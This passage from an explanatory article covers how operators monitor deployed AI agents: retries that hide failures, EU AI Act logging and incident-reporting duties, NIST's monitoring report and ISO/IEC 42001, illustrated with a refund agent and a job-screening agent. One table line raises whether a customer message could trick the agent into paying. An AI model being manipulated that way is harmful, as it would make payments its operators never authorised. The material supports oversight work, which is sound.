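| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

Naming the failed check raised the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. It damaged no correct runs, because the checks hadn't flagged any. Only this hint was clearly better than plain resampling after Dubey corrected for testing several alternatives. Hints that supplied a value recovered fewer runs than hints that named the failed check, even though 26 of the 55 values were the correct total.

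The result applies to tasks where code can recompute the answer. In another test, with 25 live runs and five kinds of injected failure, retrying fixed only one kind, sudden changes of goal, and did so in four of five runs. When a tool was broken, retrying gave the same broken result, so a second attempt won't help the refund agent find an order number with a hyphen. Rolling back the conversation doesn't reverse a payment either, so the check has to run before the payment tool.

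### Counting the retries

Suppose the shop adds this kind of repair before it fixes the list-price error, and 45% of the affected runs recover. Nine of the 20 daily failures now end with the right refund. A chart of final results shows failures falling by almost half, although the agent still chooses the wrong price on every discounted order.

Retries hide random failures even better. Suppose the agent can try up to three times and each attempt fails independently. If the failure rate per attempt rises from 10% to 30%, the share of runs that fail all three attempts rises from 0.1% to 2.7%. At the shop, failed runs would rise from fewer than one a day to about 11, while failed first attempts would rise from 40 to 120. An alert on first attempts would detect the change much sooner.

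Khatchadourian recommends giving every attempt its own identifier and keeping retries distinct from the attempts they follow, because a later success can otherwise hide the failure. The refund team should also record which check caused each retry, and apply its alert rules and regression tests to first attempts. The count of list-price errors would then stay at 20 a day until someone changes the payment tool.

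Some repeated work never appears as a retry. Dar reports a group of runs in which agents looked up the same unchanging fact about a company's infrastructure from scratch in each run. No run failed or was expensive, but together they wasted thousands of steps.

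## What do laws and standards require operators to monitor and report?

The refund team monitors its agent mainly because errors cost the shop money. An employer that uses an agent to screen job applicants has less reason to look for errors, because it never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to monitor the screening agent, but probably not the refund agent.

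### Which agents the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission says in its FAQ that the rules for AI systems also apply to them. The strictest monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. One group is regulated products and their safety components. The other is sensitive uses, which Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

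Refunds for online purchases aren't on this list, so the refund agent is probably not high-risk. Customers must know that they are dealing with an AI system, but the Act doesn't require the shop to log runs, measure the error rate or report overpayments. Other laws may still apply. For example, the shop may have to report a data breach if the agent shows one customer another's address. The European Commission cites an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act.

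Suppose a vendor sells an agent that reads job applications, rejects some and forwards the rest to a recruiter. This is an employment use, and the exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk is unlikely to cover an agent that rejects people by itself. The vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer under the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke. An employer that builds such an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

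### From logs to incident reports

The European Commission publishes the four relevant articles online: *Article 12*, *Article 26*, *Article 72* and *Article 73*.

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record relevant events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
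| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority and investigate them |

Article 12 defines the events a log must record by their purpose, such as identifying risks and supporting later monitoring. It lists specific contents only for certain biometric systems, including the time of each use and the people who checked the result. The vendor therefore has to decide whether the screening agent's log should include the passage in a CV that led to a rejection. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI systems share the work. For example, if a recruiter approves 50 rejections without opening a CV, such a log would show the 50 approvals but not that the recruiter left the CVs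 unopened.

Under Article 26, the employer must also give competent people the power to oversee the agent, and must tell applicants that it uses one. If the employer has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the agent and inform the vendor and the authority, even if no one has suffered serious harm.

Article 72 requires the vendor to collect data "actively and systematically", so waiting for complaints isn't enough. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk and let the vendor check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article doesn't specify a sample size, error rate or interval between audits.

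The deadlines in Article 73 run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, affecting people in several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

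These are maximum time limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system probably caused the incident, and may send an incomplete report first.

After reporting, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. But it must inform the authority before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the possible alterations. A vendor that usually tries new instructions until an error disappears would have to contact the authority first. It should also keep the faulty version and its logs.

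The draft gives the employer 24 hours to inform the vendor of a serious incident. If the vendor doesn't respond within another 24 hours, the employer must take over the vendor's reporting duties.

### When the rules apply

An amendment in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, including employment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendment left the core obligations unchanged.

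Sources disagree about when the duty to report incidents applies. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives the new dates for this duty too, while artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. The postponement covers the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk and contains Articles 12 and 26, but Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, so Article 73 may formally apply already. Until the classification rules apply, however, it is unclear which systems a provider would have to report on, so in practice the duty will probably apply to the screening agent from December 2027.

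Agents already on the market when the rules take effect may be exempt until someone significantly modifies them. The European Commission's FAQ describes such an exemption but still gives the original start date for the rules.

Much of the guidance is unfinished. The Act required guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. The European Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September, but the final guidance had not been published when the Future of Privacy Forum described the amended timetable in summer 2026. The guidelines on which systems are high-risk are also still a draft, and the final version is due by August 2027. Guidance on the provider's monitoring plan, including a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

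### When many small errors become a serious incident

The Act doesn't specify how many errors make a serious incident. The European Commission's draft treats misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as incidents or malfunctions, but providers have to report them only if they lead to one of the listed harms. For fundamental rights, the draft limits reports to infringements that interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". One example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. This counts even if the employer makes the final decision, as long as the employer considers only applicants the system has let through.

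The Act's definition does not include the words "on a large scale", and the draft does not define them with a number. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the definition's vague terms. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already noted that the threshold is difficult to apply uniformly.

Suppose an employer receives 5,000 applications a year, half of them from women, and the screening agent has two faults. It can't read some file formats and wrongly rejects 150 qualified people, equally often in every group. It also counts parental leave as missing experience and wrongly rejects 60 people, 55 of them women. The file error is more frequent but probably isn't reportable, because it isn't discriminatory. The leave error resembles the draft's example of exclusion by gender. For reporting, an error's cause and the people it affects matter more than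 how often it occurs.

It's uncertain whether 60 rejections count as large scale. But if the vendor has 50 such customers, the same fault affects 3,000 people a year. If the customers are in three or more EU countries, the fault might also count as a widespread infringement, which would shorten the deadline from 15 days to two. That depends on whether the applicants share a "collective interest", which isn't obvious because the draft's examples are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions.

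#### Who could notice the pattern

None of the 60 traces would look suspicious alone, since too little experience is an ordinary reason to reject an applicant. To find the error without knowing its cause, someone has to compare how often the agent rejects women and men with similar qualifications. Suppose the agent would otherwise reject 80% of each group, and the leave error raises this to 82.2% for women and 80.2% for men. Detecting this two-point difference with 80% power takes about 6,000 applications from each group, by the formula used earlier for changes in the success rate.

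| Who compares the rates | Applications per group and year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One employer | 2,500 | 2.4 years |
| Vendor with data from all 50 employers | 125,000 | about 2.5 weeks |

An employer that deletes its logs after the minimum six months would never have enough data for this comparison. The provider would have enough within weeks if the employers shared their data and the jobs were comparable. This is a good argument for giving the provider its own monitoring duty.

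The vendor may still lack the information it needs to compare groups, because applications don't always state a person's gender and rarely state their ethnic origin. The 2026 amendment lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it doesn't oblige them to look for bias. If the vendor never compares groups, it may never learn of the leave error, in which case the reporting period won't start. Incident reporting therefore depends on how seriously the provider takes its duty to monitor.

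### NIST's account of the missing methods

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4) in March 2026. For the report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with practitioners in April and May 2025, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the material into six categories of monitoring. The questions below apply these categories to the refund agent.

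| Category | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still refund the amount charged? |
| Operational | Do the order database and the payment tool respond in time? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand its replies? |
| Security | Can a customer's message trick it into making a payment? |
| Compliance | Does it follow consumer and data protection law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do its errors mainly affect certain groups? |

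Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they lacked trusted guidelines, often didn't know what to measure, and were unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly. They also lacked "ground truth", or confirmed correct answers to check the system against, because these often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. The refund team can calculate the right amount, but the employer has no such reference for the applicants it rejected. Nobody has a complete set of logs either, because the parts of a system often run on different machines and are run by different companies.

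Workshop participants also asked how often to monitor a system and how monitoring differs from an audit, but Rao and colleagues don't answer either question. Their report describes problems and imposes no duties.

The report shows which difficulties practitioners mention, but not how common or serious they are. The workshops relied on written notes, and two reviewers sorted the statements. The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but its attendance figures for the three events add up to 216.

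### Standards and audits of other things

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An organisation that follows it must decide what to monitor and measure, how and when, and then evaluate the results and keep records. It must also carry out internal audits at planned intervals, choose objective and impartial auditors, and report their findings to management. If something doesn't meet the requirements, the organisation must deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check whether its correction worked.

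An internal audit under this standard examines the management system. At the refund shop, the auditor would ask whether the team had read its monthly sample and followed its own procedure, and how it had dealt with the errors, but wouldn't need to read 300 traces. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a certificate shows that the shop has a process for finding wrong refunds, but not how many it pays.

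The annual audits in Illinois SB 315, which start in 2028, apply to large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. They don't cover a shop or employer that uses such a model in its agent. An audit of the developer wouldn't reveal that the refund agent sends the list price to the payment tool, because that error comes from how the shop connected the model to its own systems.

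### The case for duties and the objections

The European Commission's draft gives four reasons for incident reports: early warning, accountability, timely correction and public trust. Early warning seems the most convincing reason to report repeated errors, because an authority that receives reports from several providers can recognise a pattern that no single provider can see. Companies also have little incentive to share such information voluntarily. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned competitive pressure, and one study in the review cites legal exposure and trade secrets as reasons for secrecy.

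The most common objection to monitoring is its cost. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank can't afford to retain and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call, and that checking outputs with another model adds to the expense. Real-time classifiers at Anthropic increased the cost of running its models by 23%. The company reduced the increase to about 1% by applying a light check to all traffic and a more expensive check only to suspicious traffic. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend adjusting monitoring to the risk of each deployment, as the AI Act does by concentrating its duties on high-risk systems. This partly answers the objection, but a small vendor of screening software still has to pay for its monitoring.

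The privacy objection is harder to resolve by spending more. The screening agent's logs contain applicants' names, work histories and perhaps health information, and the vendor needs logs from many employers to find the leave error. According to one paper in the NIST review, companies may be unable to share activity logs legally without consent, and contracts with business customers can also prevent sharing. The employers could send only counts of accepted and rejected applicants by gender and type of job. Those counts would be enough to detect the difference, but the vendor would still need some individual traces to identify parental leave as the cause.

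Critics can also object that the law requires monitoring before anyone has agreed on how to do it. A vendor could write a plan that tracks response times and complaints, follow it exactly and never compare rejection rates for women and men. Until the guidance appears, it is unclear whether an authority would accept that plan. But if the requirement waited for agreed methods, employers could use screening agents in the meantime without having to monitor them under this law. Some of the necessary methods already exist, such as the ordinary statistics used to compare two rejection rates.
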